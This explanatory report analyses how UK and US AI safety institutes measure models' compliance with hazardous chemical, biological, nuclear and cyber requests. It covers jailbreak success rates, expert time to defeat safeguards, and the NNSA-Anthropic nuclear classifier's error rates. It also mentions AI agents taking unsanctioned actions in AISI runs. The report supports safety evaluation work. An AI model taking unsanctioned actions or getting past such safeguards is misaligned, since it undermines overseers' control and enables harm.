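A configuration is a version of a model together with its active safeguards. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, which are suitable for measuring capability but not compliance.

Testing a model without safeguards might still put an upper limit on the product's compliance rate. Suppose the model answers 95 of 100 real hazardous requests without safeguards. If the product is otherwise the same and its safeguards only add refusals, it should answer no more than 95. Its compliance rate could then be anywhere from zero to 95%, so the test barely narrows the range.

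AISI's Zero Energy results, published in December 2026, show how the problem affects public discussion. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network in every completed run. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports the NCSC's warning that these versions lacked barriers that the public versions have. OpenAI added that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. The finding about capability still stands, and it is consistent with OpenAI's reply because AISI didn't measure how often the released product would refuse the same task.

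AISI also disabled safeguards in an earlier cyber test. In July it ran agents with internet access, based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that the internet access and disabled safeguards limit how directly the results apply to ordinary customers.

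The institute also tests safeguards. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Such a test needs the safeguards on, so it comes closer to measuring compliance, but it measures how long experts take to get past them. Finding how often the model complies when people simply ask would need a separate count.

A compliance test needs the production configuration, the one users get. Before release this may not exist, because a developer can keep adjusting its filters until launch day and afterwards. A model may also have several production configurations. OpenAI requires an additional safety review before it gives users broader access to GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber functions, so two customers of the same model can face different safeguards. If a developer did the same for biology, a compliance rate measured on an approved scientist's account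 would not apply to the public. A published rate therefore needs to come with the model version, date, account type and a list of active safeguards.

Testing again after release would solve much of this, and CAISI's agreements provide for it. An institute can do this through an ordinary account, though a long series of weapons questions should get the account suspended. A suspension would suggest that the safeguards work, but it would end the test. If the developer exempts the account from suspension, the test no longer covers account monitoring. Testers could use an exempt account to measure how often the model complies, then use ordinary accounts to see how many requests they can send before the developer intervenes.

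### How the law limits testers and developers

US nuclear law mainly restricts who may see the prompts and answers. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes information the government has declassified. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States can be sentenced to life in prison.

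Because the Act classifies such information from the moment it exists, a model that worked out a correct weapon-design detail from public sources might produce Restricted Data in its answer. It is unsettled whether the law reaches that far. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided the question. A cautious tester would treat the answers as classified, which would keep a developer's uncleared staff from reading them. NNSA and Anthropic dealt with part of this problem by building a filter together.

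Export controls can restrict all of the first three permissions. Under US export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a deemed export, even if it happens in the United States. The rules don't apply to published information, but the prompts and answers in a restricted test are unpublished. An American chemist might need a licence, or an exemption for government work, to send a British colleague a model's answer about producing a chemical agent.

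In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls the step unprecedented. DW reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The department later withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

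Read literally, the letter also covered AISI's researchers in London. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords debate, held while both models were unavailable, in which a minister confirmed that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That access would have needed a licence if Anthropic had given it while the letter was in force.

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence, security or international relations without authority. AISI recruits from technology companies and universities, and many of its staff will presumably go back. They can't take protected prompts or answers with them, even to check an old result.

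Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence for anyone to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the Act has said that this includes academic research and journalism. A university researcher who saves a model's answers about explosives can cite that provision. A company or charity doing the same work would have to persuade a court that its excuse was reasonable, which gives it a reason to use sanitized requests or work with the government.

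### What happens when a developer withholds a model

AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the goodwill of the leading developers. That goodwill seemed secure in April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing.

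By September, AISI's access looked less secure. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, he added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it declined because the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

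Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official called it standing policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The request would have delayed AISI's access without ending it, but AISI tries to report problems before release, so a delay matters a great deal.

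The White House then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the reported request and the restoration of access.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). His announcement named no other model, so it doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's statement about the Zero Energy test is better evidence that early access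 had resumed, because the company said AISI had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Britain could make testing compulsory. Narayan defended the voluntary system in Parliament in July, but said that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't release an American company from a US export order. The law would also have to specify which configuration is tested, or a developer could comply by handing over a version that no customer would use.

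US testing is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409 specifies that its provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Its voluntary framework gives the US government up to 30 days' access to certain models before a developer releases them to other trusted partners. AISI may therefore receive those models later than US agencies, even if every party cooperates.

Dependence on companies' consent could also bias the evidence. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to report leniently on the current one, but AISI's record suggests otherwise, since it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A company that expects a bad result can also decline the test, and this bias is harder to rule out because outsiders learn of a refusal only if someone reports it.

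Losing early access, though, matters less for a test of compliance than for a test of capability. Once a company releases a model, an institute can test it through an ordinary account or, if the model is open-weight (its developer publishes the underlying files), download it without asking anyone. But Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the prime minister in November 2026, says companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Employees and selected partners could still put hazardous requests to a model that is never released, and an institute could measure its compliance only if the developer gave it access.

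## What the institutes' tests have found about compliance

AISI and CAISI have published several results on how models respond to harmful requests, including some about chemistry and biology. In most of these tests, the testers made requests both directly and with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The compliance rate under a jailbreak measures how well the safeguards hold against someone who knows how to attack them. It can approach 100% even for a model that refuses nearly all direct requests, so a compliance rate means little unless the reader knows whether the testers used a jailbreak.

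### Five unnamed models in 2024

AISI's first published results came from an exercise in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute tested five publicly available language models. It published the findings that May, identifying the models only by colour, and reported safeguard results for four of them: Red, Purple, Blue and Green.

The testers took harmful questions from two sets. One was part of HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers many kinds of harm. AISI wrote the other and kept it private. It said the private questions were about "particular capabilities of concern" and asked for harmful information that people are unlikely to need for a benign purpose.

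AISI asked the questions both plainly and with a jailbreak it had developed for the model being tested. It tuned each jailbreak on a small group of questions and measured it on others, so the results don't just reflect tuning to particular questions. AISI used a grading model, backed up by human experts, to judge whether the replies complied. It reported compliance for the first reply and for the most compliant of five.

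When testers asked without using a jailbreak, most models had fairly low compliance rates, but Green complied with 28% of the private questions. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* gives the range across models as 8% to 28% on those questions, and 56% to 100% on the first attempt with a jailbreak. Over five jailbreak attempts, every model complied at least once with almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) puts that rate at 90% to 100%.

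The same models answered a public and a private set of questions, so this was an early version of the comparison that could show whether public benchmarks predict behaviour on real requests. It provides only limited evidence. AISI's written findings give no HarmBench rate to compare with Green's 28%. The highest compliance rate without a jailbreak apparently came from the private set, which is weak evidence that the public questions understated compliance. With jailbreaks and five attempts, the rates on both sets were too close to 100% to reveal any difference between them.

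Even a clear gap between the two sets would have been hard to interpret. Developers can train a model to refuse the questions in a public benchmark, but HarmBench had been out for only about two months, so this probably wouldn't have been the main cause in 2024. It is a much better explanation for a gap measured today. The private questions may also have been more technical or sounded less obviously harmful. Nobody matched them individually with HarmBench questions, so the results can't separate these explanations.

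AISI did not say how many of the private questions concerned chemistry or biology, or how dangerous a full answer would have been. It checked correctness only on harmless questions about similar subjects, which it gave the models with and without the jailbreak, and found no substantial drop with the jailbreak. This suggests that the jailbroken answers to harmful questions were about as good as the models could manage, but it doesn't show how good they were.

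In the same exercise, the models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and most of the models performed about as well as people with PhD-level training. Those questions tested capability. Green's 28% compliance figure came from a different set, so the two results together don't show that Green gave away expert knowledge of weapons 28% of the time. When AISI graded the science answers, its grading model almost never accepted an answer that human experts considered wrong, but it agreed with them much less on what was partly right. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the grading model and the humans scored 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans. Compliance tests could have the same problem, because partial answers are also the hardest to judge for compliance.

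### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested by both institutes

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI (which later became CAISI) and UK AISI had each run their own tests on a version of the model before its release that October.

The American testers used HarmBench requests about cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A grading model scored the helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to refusals and to replies that added little or nothing to what the user had written. When the testers asked directly, 98% of replies scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the replies scored 4 or 5.

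The 98% figure is a clear result for a named model, which is rare in this field. But it combines all three categories, so the rate for chemistry and biology could be somewhat higher or lower, and that category includes drugs as well as weapons. The requests were also publicly available and showed obvious bad intent, so the 2% is not a reliable guide to how the model would handle a real request in professional language.

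The British testers again used a public and a private set of requests. The public set was drawn from the same three HarmBench categories. The private set, Criminal Activity, contained 115 requests that AISI had written in consultation with the Home Office. AISI used 46 of them, covering self-harm and violence, fraud, and illegal trade. The table gives compliance rates under a jailbreak that AISI had developed for the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

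| Question set | Previous version, one attempt | Upgraded version, one attempt | Upgraded version, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (public) | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| Criminal Activity (private) | 97.1% | 71.8% | 85.3% |

This time, compliance was higher on the public questions than on the private ones. AISI suggests that its jailbreaks suited technical questions, which are more common in HarmBench. If so, the gap comes from the subject matter and the attack rather than from one set being public. It may also be partly chance, since a six-point difference is small when one set has so few questions.

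The gap between public and private results was 1.6 percentage points for the previous version, 6 for the upgraded one, and 12.5 when the upgraded version had five attempts. A prediction of the upgraded version's private results based on its public results and the previous version's gap would have been wrong, even though the same developer released the two models only four months apart.

For CBRN, the larger problem is that the private set didn't cover it. The comparison has actual numbers on both sides, but it can't show how models treat dangerous chemistry or biology compared with sanitized versions.

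AISI also tested the model as an agent. Without a jailbreak, it complied with 12.9% of harmful tasks that required it to use several tools, a much higher rate than the American testers found for single questions. The difference is consistent with refusal training working less well for agents, but the comparison is only suggestive because the scoring differed and none of the agent tasks were about chemistry or biology. They covered subjects such as terrorism, fraud and cybercrime.

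The institutes examined biology separately from safeguards. US AISI measured capability with LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark of practical research questions. The findings published in May did not name the models. In November the model was named, but UK AISI withheld its biological findings.

The testers acknowledged some of these limits in the report. The British testers wanted requests closer to what real attackers would send, and better measures of the quality of answers to malicious requests, particularly very difficult ones. The American testers wanted tasks and grading more closely based on high-impact misuse. These changes would bring a compliance test closer to real hazardous requests but also make it harder to publish.

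### From rates to hours of expert effort

By late 2025, AISI was measuring safeguards partly by how long it took to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

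AISI reports a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak models on requests for help with biological misuse, based on tests of two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model using a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests. The later model took the expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, which succeeded on 89%.

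The safeguards improved greatly when measured by the effort needed to bypass them, although the two success rates alone suggest little improvement. The added effort matters most for people with little skill, since AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its expert did. A well-funded group could presumably pay for seven hours of expert time, but seven hours of suspicious requests would also give a developer more chances to detect the attack through account monitoring.

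The fortyfold figure comes from one pair of models, though, and the time needed to find a weakness depends on who is looking and partly on luck. AISI doesn't name the models or publish the requests. It also cautions that the success rates don't measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Its finding that universal jailbreaks preserve accuracy partly addresses the first limitation but not the second.

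Other comparisons in the report show that the improvement was uneven. For one model, finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological misuse. Finding one took 20 minutes for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed model. The time needed for biological requests differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies.

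AISI attributes part of this pattern to safeguards that target a single kind of request, such as an extra monitoring model for biology. On a public benchmark that averages over many kinds of harm, a company could therefore greatly improve its defences against biological misuse with little change in its overall score, or raise its overall score without strengthening those defences. The times that AISI gives are for biological misuse and may not apply to chemistry, because a filter trained on dangerous biology won't necessarily recognize a dangerous chemical synthesis.

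Newer and more capable models are not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The competition tested agents on many kinds of malicious request, so the result isn't specific to biology. Still, it supports AISI's view that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them, and it is a reason not to assume that a compliance rate measured on an older model applies to a new one.

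All of these figures come from attacks by experts. The report's most direct evidence about simply asking is a brief remark that coverage can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI doesn't say how often this happened, so the remark could describe a handful of badly covered questions or a substantial share of them. The difference matters a great deal for judging the risk from people with no expertise in jailbreaking.

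Developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, can also describe government tests. A card identifies the model the institute tested, which AISI's own trends report does not. But the developer writes the card and chooses which findings to include. It has more reason to mention a weakness it has fixed than to publish the share of biological requests its model answered. Readers should therefore check whether a card gives the institute's own numbers or only mentions that the institute took part.

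### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published named results for several open-weight Chinese models, which it can test without anyone's permission.

The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 evaluation, in which NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of "overtly malicious requests" under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists three DeepSeek models and four American systems in the evaluation, and gives phishing and malware as examples of what the jailbroken models helped with.

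The 94% therefore measures how often DeepSeek complied when jailbroken, and the examples come from cybercrime. It shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which DeepSeek helps with chemical or biological weapons. It also doesn't show how often the model would comply with the same requests without a jailbreak. The gap between Chinese and American models might be larger or smaller in that case.

In its next DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI (2026) measured performance and running cost, but not compliance. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and published the results in May. The model answered 90% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, which tests capability with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

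Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a test of biological compliance. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Beijing company. CAISI tested it and several other models on a private benchmark of "select sensitive biological queries", with and without public jailbreaks. A grading model judged whether each reply fully complied, and CAISI also measured how many of the question's relevant keywords each reply contained.

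GLM-5.2 answered these queries less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, whether or not CAISI used a jailbreak. It also gave more detail than the American models. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed, so a jailbreak can appear to work while making a model less useful to the attacker.

Of CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models, this one comes closest to what a reader would want to know, because it names the models, tests them on biology, includes plain requests, and describes the safeguards. The American models, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same safeguards as the public versions, including any subject-specific filters the developer had set up. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters, as someone who downloaded them would.

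This comparison fairly shows what users can get, but not how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because some of the American advantage probably comes from filters. CAISI cautions that the Chinese models might behave differently through their developers' own services, where a company can also add filters. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training, so its measured compliance rate is a lower limit on what a determined user could get.

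CAISI doesn't say how many biological queries it used, and it ranks the models in the text but gives their compliance rates only in a chart. More importantly, "sensitive" could cover anything from a question that makes a biologist slightly uneasy to one whose answer would be a serious step towards a weapon. The benchmark also doesn't assess accuracy, so in the bread example, a reply could mention yeast, kneading and the oven and still give a recipe that doesn't work.

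The same assessment has better evidence about the effect of wording, though it comes from cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI also had it work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved writing software to exploit real weaknesses. These tasks stated no malicious purpose, and it never refused. They also differed from the requests in form, so stated purpose may not fully explain the result. If GLM-5.2's biological safeguards work the same way, its compliance rate on CAISI's biological queries would depend heavily on how openly they stated a harmful purpose.

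For the assessment, CAISI used DeepSeek V4 as one of the Chinese comparison models in its security and safeguard tests. If the biology benchmark included it, as the description suggests, it answered sensitive queries more often than GLM-5.2 did. In May, CAISI had not reported how DeepSeek V4 responded to such queries.

Later that July, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers the cyber capabilities of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it adds nothing on compliance with chemical or biological requests.

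### What the published results support

In published tests of harmful requests in general, well-defended models have refused most of the time when someone states a harmful purpose and doesn't use a jailbreak, though the refusal rate has varied a great deal between models. Experts have still been able to get past the safeguards, but the effort this takes has risen sharply for biological misuse in some models. The American models that CAISI tested answered sensitive biological queries less often than the Chinese ones.

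It is much harder to derive a compliance rate for real hazardous requests from these results. Some of AISI's private biological requests may well have been real, since AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. But the rates it published for those requests come from jailbreaks. The rates for plain requests come from HarmBench, from private questions whose subject AISI described only loosely, and from CAISI's "sensitive" queries. None of these tests combines a known level of hazard, a plain request, the public version of the model and a check that the answer would work.

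Rates from different tests can't fill the gap. For example, the 2% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 89% from the trends report don't show how far a current model's rate would rise from plain requests to requests under attack, because the two figures come from different models, requests and scoring rules. The 2% also isn't specific to biology.

The institutes also publish only some of their results, and outsiders don't know how representative those are. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government. AISI withheld its biological findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An institute might withhold a result because it is alarming, because it would embarrass a company whose cooperation the institute needs, or because nobody had time to write it up. The withheld compliance rates could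 therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

For now, the results are more useful for ranking safeguards than for estimating how often they fail. If two models face the same private requests under comparable conditions and one answers far more of them, the comparison is useful even if outsiders can't read the requests. But the ranking might change with more dangerous requests, because a filter that catches borderline requests by their alarming words could miss an unusual request that is far more dangerous.

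## Passing classified expertise to a developer: the nuclear classifier

None of these published results covers nuclear weapons. The fullest public account of nuclear testing comes from a partnership between NNSA and Anthropic. It began with weapons specialists questioning Claude in a Top Secret environment and led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and benign. Anthropic published figures for the classifier but not how often Claude had answered the specialists' questions.

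### A year of red-teaming

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios made the work public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, reporting that the pilot would run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

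The descriptions of the testing leave its purpose slightly unclear. According to Axios, Anthropic wanted to make sure the model wasn't sharing dangerous information, which is a question of whether it complies with dangerous requests. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, spoke of testing AI's "ability to generate outputs" that could pose nuclear or radiological risks, which sounds more like a test of what the model can do. Neither description specifies which safeguards were switched on.

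Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive. It said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

### How NNSA's knowledge reached Anthropic

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic started working on defences. Anthropic says the hardest part was the limits on what they could share with each other, not the technical work. NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

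NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators, based on what its staff had learned from red-teaming. The indicators help to distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. In the bread example, inspectors who are not allowed to reveal the recipe could still tell a developer that questions about rising times matter more than questions about the price of flour.

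Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it compares to an email spam filter. To test it, the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. A spokesperson told FedScoop that, to protect privacy, the company generated prompts instead of using real conversations.

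Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the cycle.

Labels are a good way to get expert judgement out of a classified setting because a weapons scientist can mark a question as concerning without explaining what makes it dangerous. But many labels together would reveal roughly which kinds of questions the government considers concerning, and so would the classifier itself to anyone who could query it freely. NNSA presumably had to consider what the full set of labels might reveal, as well as each label on its own.

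The procedure leaves two doubts about the test results. If NNSA's experts saw the classifier's score before they judged a prompt, they may have gone along with it in borderline cases. The results would be more convincing if the experts had labelled the prompts without seeing any scores. The repeated refinement could also have inflated the results if Anthropic didn't keep some prompts back for a final test, and it doesn't say whether it did.

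### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected to say they were harmful conversations labelled benign.

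Anthropic did not give separate totals for harmful and benign prompts, but the three rates imply the proportions. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is the author's, not Anthropic's. The classifier got 3.8% of all labels wrong, and every error was a harmful prompt it missed. Since it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, these must have made up 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the total. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful and 81 benign prompts.

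The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but 81 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If it wrongly flagged a share *p* of all such prompts, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 81 attempts would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 3.6%.

Even this limit is somewhat optimistic, because it depends on the prompts being independent. Prompts generated from the same NNSA examples probably resemble one another, in which case 81 of them provide less evidence than 81 unrelated conversations would. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97% based on 219 harmful prompts.

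The 96% accuracy figure reported in much of the coverage depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% on a set that was half harmful and half benign. If only one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

### Why rare conversations lead to false alarms

Concerning prompts made up nearly three quarters of the test set, but they must be a tiny fraction of what people ask Claude. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare. The difference matters because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every conversation is harmless.

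If one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, ten million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them at its reported detection rate. The table shows how many benign conversations it would also flag at different false-alarm rates. The share of concerning conversations and the false-alarm rates are assumptions, except for the 3.6% limit calculated above.

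| Benign conversations flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 95 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's test result is compatible with every row. Anthropic would have needed about 300,000 benign test prompts with no false alarms to rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.001%.

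The upper rows are probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole, because a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag 1% of conversations about holiday plans or spreadsheets. Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 concerns anything nuclear, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones among them but no other benign conversations. Ten million conversations would then produce about 100 false alarms, and about half of all flags would be correct. A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate can therefore be nearly useless or fairly good, depending on whether that rate applies to all conversations or only to nuclear ones. Anthropic's benign prompts seem to have been about nuclear subjects, so the test doesn't directly measure false alarms in other conversations.

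The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. A thousand false alarms may be tolerable if each only sends a conversation to a second program for review, but if each blocks an answer, a thousand students could be left without help with their reactor physics.

### What happened with real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

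Anthropic found real conversations more complex and surprising than its synthetic prompts, which had been clearly harmful or clearly benign. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. It therefore did not repeat its perfect score on benign prompts in real use, even though NNSA's indicators were supposed to help it recognize benign discussion of nuclear policy.

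Anthropic says a further step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes. A system reviews multiple flagged conversations together, and the additional context showed that these were harmless discussions of current events. This is plausible, because one question about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious alone but much less so beside many similar questions about the same news.

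Anthropic did not publish how many flags the classifier raised or how many the summarizing step dismissed, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is most accurate. A summary could also hide a real attempt among many harmless conversations. The review happens after the classifier flags a conversation, so it would come too late to help a user whose answer the classifier had blocked.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier also catches concerning prompts. Anthropic's red team was using deliberately concerning prompts in routine tests, unaware that the company had deployed the classifier, and the classifier flagged them. Because the team had not adapted its prompts to the classifier, this was a fairer check than a planned demonstration. But such prompts are probably more like the clear-cut synthetic ones than like the questions of someone trying to avoid attention.

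The concerning conversations that the classifier missed are harder to count. Someone would have to read through conversations it didn't flag, and at a rate of one concerning conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Privacy makes this harder still, because NNSA's experts are best able to recognize a subtle case, but Anthropic designed the procedure to avoid showing them users' conversations.

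### Why detection is not refusal

The classifier's detection rate doesn't show how often Claude complies with nuclear weapons requests. A flagged conversation may contain a refusal or a complete answer. Anthropic says the classifier can identify concerning questions in real time, but describes the deployed version as monitoring traffic. If the classifier only monitors, it has no immediate effect on compliance, although Anthropic could later suspend the user.

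Even if the classifier blocked everything it flagged, its 5.2% miss rate would not be the rate at which users get answers to weapons questions. A user gets an answer only when Claude would give one and the classifier misses the question. Suppose people ask 100 real weapons questions, Claude's own training lets it answer 10 of them, and the classifier misses five. Between zero and five answers get through, depending on how many of the missed questions are among the 10 that Claude would answer. The overlap could well be large, because an unusual wording that gets past the model's training may get past the classifier too.

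NNSA and Anthropic also published no score on classified prompts for either Claude or the classifier. NNSA's specialists had questioned Claude in an environment suited to the most sensitive questions, but the classifier's published results come from synthetic substitutes. A score on the specialists' own questions would have helped to show whether the substitutes were easier to detect, a comparison needed for calibration. A single percentage would reveal little about the questions, but NNSA might have a reason to withhold it, because an attacker who saw a low detection rate would know that the classifier is worth trying to evade.

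### Doubts about whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

The practical value of this work depends on whether a chatbot could bring anyone closer to a nuclear weapon. One reason to doubt that it could is that much of the relevant knowledge has been public for decades. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, describes how an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. Phillips called himself a below-average physics student. A weapon also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply, and specialists usually consider obtaining this material the main obstacle.

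In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. She was talking about the company's safety policy, not the nuclear classifier, but the classifier is an obvious example of the kind of priority she criticizes.

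Phillips's design can also support the opposite view. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, even though every source was public, so officials evidently thought the assembled design was more dangerous than its scattered parts. Language models are good at assembling scattered information, and they can do it for people less patient than Phillips. Some nuclear threats don't require a bomb. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, also covers the use of AI to target facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials.

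In an October 2024 statement quoted by the CITP Blog, Anthropic said that models had come "substantially closer" to posing real cyber and CBRN risks. This was a developer's judgement about several kinds of risk together, and it doesn't show that Claude could help with a nuclear weapon.

NNSA's red-teaming probably produced the best evidence on this disagreement, but its findings are unpublished. They can't be inferred from the decision to build a classifier, because NNSA might have found answers that worried its specialists, or found nothing alarming and wanted a defence ready for later models. If the sceptics are right, a high compliance rate on nuclear requests would matter less than the same rate in biology, and wrongly flagging students and engineers would be harder to justify.

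### Other developers and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the companies could do this easily. Each company would still have to test its classifier on its own users' conversations, where Anthropic's false alarms appeared.

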